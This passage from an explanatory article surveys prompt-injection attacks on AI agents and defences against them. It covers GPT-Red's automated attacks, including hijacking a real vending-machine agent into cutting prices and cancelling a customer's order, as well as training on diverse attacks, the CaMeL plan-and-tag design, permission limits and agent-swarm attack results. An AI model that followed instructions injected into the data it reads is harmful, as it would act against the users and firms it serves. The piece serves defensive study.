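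On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. After practicing in a simulation, it also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

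GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to attack than its predecessors. One class of direct attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also resists more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and web browsing. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

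This is strong evidence that training can remove known weaknesses without making a model less useful, but weaker evidence that it protects against attacks GPT-Red never found, because the model was trained against the same attacker that OpenAI used for some of the tests.

When a model is trained to resist attacks, the variety of the attacks seems to matter more than their number. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by a team from KTH in Sweden, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

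| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to near-duplicates. Once a tool found an attack that worked, it tended to reuse it with different wording, so the model was trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

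A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.1), but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The experiment also compared collections from two different tools, which may differ in more than variety. It doesn't show that adding attacks to an existing collection makes a model worse. In practice, a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the vendor also reports how many different techniques those attacks used.

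*AutoPI* (2026) measures that variety by sorting attacks into 34 techniques. On three sets of AgentDojo tasks, its own attacker succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a rival, AutoDojo. The gap in variety was larger, with AutoPI's successes covering 31 techniques and AutoDojo's covering 21.

PIPETTE, a training system described in Zorz's article, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%.

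### CaMeL

The defenses described so far all depend on a model recognizing or resisting hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, instead restricts what the text can affect even if it misleads a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models and to the long-standing security practice of tracking where information comes from and who may receive it.

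CaMeL starts with a privileged model, which reads the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the manager's request to pay this morning's invoice, the program might do the following:

1. Fetch this morning's email from the paper supplier.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the total and the invoice number.
3. Look up the supplier's account number in the payee directory.
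4. Transfer the total to that account, with the invoice number as the reference.

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. At the second step, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return data in a set form, here an amount and an invoice number. If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the quarantined model might return a wrong value, but it can't call the mail tool or send instructions back to the privileged model.

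The interpreter stores each value with tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, that record the value's sources and who may read it. The total has a tag showing that it came from the email, and the account number has one showing that it came from the directory. If the program computed a new value from both, that value would depend on both sources.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the parameters and their tags against a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the call. One policy might allow a transfer only if the account number came from the directory. Another might stop a confidential contract from going to anyone not on its list of permitted readers. The tags are necessary because splitting the models protects only the plan. Without tags, the quarantined model could still supply an attacker's account number to a correctly planned transfer.

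CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful, as its low task completion rate on FactAuthBench showed. A plan written in advance also can't handle a request to do whatever an email says. Someone has to write the policies, and overly strict ones block legitimate tasks.

CaMeL's use of Python is also a problem, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), because features such as dynamic typing make it difficult to analyze a plan before it runs or to guarantee where information will flow. The paper still describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain their models, because it works without access to a model's internals.

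CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail near the end. It also has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task, such as that every open security ticket must eventually be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, their system shows the privileged model how it does so, and the model can write a new plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans.

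### Compiling a plan for the web

CaMeL works best when tools have fixed meanings. A transfer tool always makes a transfer, but a click on a web page may open a product, buy it or delete it, depending on what is under the cursor. A web agent may also have to open a page to find its buttons, and by then it has read the seller's text.

Piet and colleagues therefore propose that web agents "compile" a task before they read any page. A model writes a complete program from the user's request and a trusted description of what the website can do. The program calls named functions, such as searching a catalog or adding an item to a cart, rather than clicking and typing. Like CaMeL, it can use models without tools to interpret text, but nothing on a page can add a step. Both designs separate planning from reading, but CaMeL focuses more on tracking and restricting individual values, while Piet and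 colleagues concentrate on the missing interface between websites and programs.

To see how many tasks would fit, six annotators examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shopping, forum, mapping and other sites. They judged that an ordinary program could do 699 of them (81%) without using a model while it ran. The other 161 needed a model for some interpretation, such as deciding whether a review was negative, but none required a new plan partway through.

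These are judgments about what would be possible if every website offered a complete and trustworthy interface, not results from a working agent. The simulated forum's existing interface supported only 33% of its 129 tasks, although the annotators thought a complete one could support all of them. Someone would have to build and maintain such an interface for each site. If a model helps write it while looking at live pages, an attacker's review or comment could corrupt the interface, and every later task would use the corrupted version.

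This approach may also work better on WebArena than on real users' requests, because WebArena's tasks have definite goals. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that a request to read one's email and complete all the action items in it would still need an agent that plans as it reads.

### Why a fixed plan can't vouch for a value

The table shows how far this protection extends in the invoice example. The assistant follows the four-step plan above, under a policy that the account number must come from the directory and the amount may come from the email.

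| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The email tells the assistant to forward the mailbox | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step |
| The email gives a different account number | The assistant ignores it, because the plan uses the directory |
| The email states a total of $1,488 instead of $1,240 | The firm overpays by $248 |
| The directory contains a false account number | The firm pays the wrong account |

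The plan fixes which tools the assistant calls and where each value comes from. In the last two cases, the assistant calls the right tools in the right order, and every value comes from an approved source. The tags are also accurate, but they record only that the total came from the email, not whether the supplier charged that much.

A stricter policy doesn't solve this. One of the sample rules from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the honest payment of $1,240 as well as the overpayment, because both amounts come from the email. To tell the two apart, the firm would still need a record that the email's author doesn't control, such as its purchase order.

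A fixed plan can also contain branches. When the manager asks the assistant to pay the invoice today only if it is overdue, an attacker can trigger or prevent the payment by putting a false due date in the email. Piet and colleagues count this manipulation as a remaining risk, but point out that an attacker can't cause any action outside the plan.

### Permissions and confirmation

A firm can limit the damage from an attack that gets past its defenses. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model can use any tool the model can call. The most important protections are therefore ordinary software rules that restrict the system's actions, whatever the model outputs. A transfer tool that can pay only existing suppliers, and no more than $2,000 a day, limits the firm's loss even if the assistant follows every instruction an attacker inserts.

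He also recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges, a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant reads a stranger's email, it shouldn't be able to do anything the stranger couldn't. CaMeL's quarantined model is one way to do this. Taken literally, though, the principle would prevent the assistant from ever paying an invoice that arrived by email, so the developer has to let some data through and decide how.

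Permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that an agent allowed to send email can leak data in a plausible email. David C therefore recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed calls may give an early warning.

Human confirmation is another common safeguard, and it can help because a person may have information the software lacks. A manager who remembers a quote of $1,240 could stop a payment of $1,488. But confirmation works only if people still pay attention and can see the relevant detail, which the confirmation box in the WhatsApp demonstration partly hid.

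Frequent requests also encourage people to turn confirmation off, as users of Claude for Chrome could do with "Act without asking". Systems should probably ask for confirmation only before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and show why they are asking, for example that the account number differs from the one in the directory.

### Whether training can solve the problem

David C thinks developers should treat prompt injection as a permanent risk to manage and be suspicious of any product that claims to stop it. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The best theoretical support for this view is that a model processes instructions and data in the same way, so training can only change how likely it is to confuse them. The best experimental support in 2025 came from the study by Nasr and colleagues,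 in which all 12 defenses failed.

The case for training has become stronger since then. Besides OpenAI's results, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena. Every new defense used to break quickly, but human attackers are now finding fewer attacks that work on some of the best models.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompt injection is nearly solved. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the model's task, with parameters that matched the attack's goal almost exactly. Most of the calls were harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model follows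 instructions from the wrong source, rather than whether it recognizes something dangerous.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every try.

| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
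| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. The results lend support to both sides of the dispute. Against the same attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 1%, so newer models can be far more robust. But Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack until the researchers used an attacker model as capable as itself. A test in which no attack succeeds may therefore reflect the limits of the attacker.

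The figures also suggest that the two sides are partly measuring different things. If each attempt had a constant chance of about 0.13% of succeeding, 34% of scenarios would be broken within 320 attempts, so Gemini 4 Argon's losses are compatible with a very low success rate per attempt.

The test was harder on the models than most real attacks would be, because the researchers turned off Google's external filters and gave the attacker a detailed score after each try. Models might also be more willing to follow a harmless injected instruction, such as logging someone's blood pressure, than a harmful one, such as sending their savings to a stranger. In a small test with the product's filters on, an attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. That is a much lower rate, even though the target was the least robust of the four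 Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues didn't test any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their study doesn't show how well GPT-Red's training would hold up against their attacker.

How well defenses hold up depends largely on whether defenders can stay ahead of the attackers they face. A company can train its next model against its strongest internal attacker, while most criminals have to use public models. When open models were the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in at least 96% of scenarios. But open models improve, and an agent released today may still be in use when stronger ones appear. The three open models were also very easy to attack, so companies that build agents on them get little of the benefit that training has brought to other models.

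The two camps are closer on practice than on theory. OpenAI still uses layered safeguards and monitoring alongside training, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenses shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. David C supports techniques that make a model less likely to obey instructions in data. They differ over how much authority a well-trained model should have. Someone who expects training to keep working might let the invoice assistant pay any account it finds, once its measured failure rate is low enough. If the firm followed David C's advice, it would keep the list of approved payees and the spending limit however good the model became.
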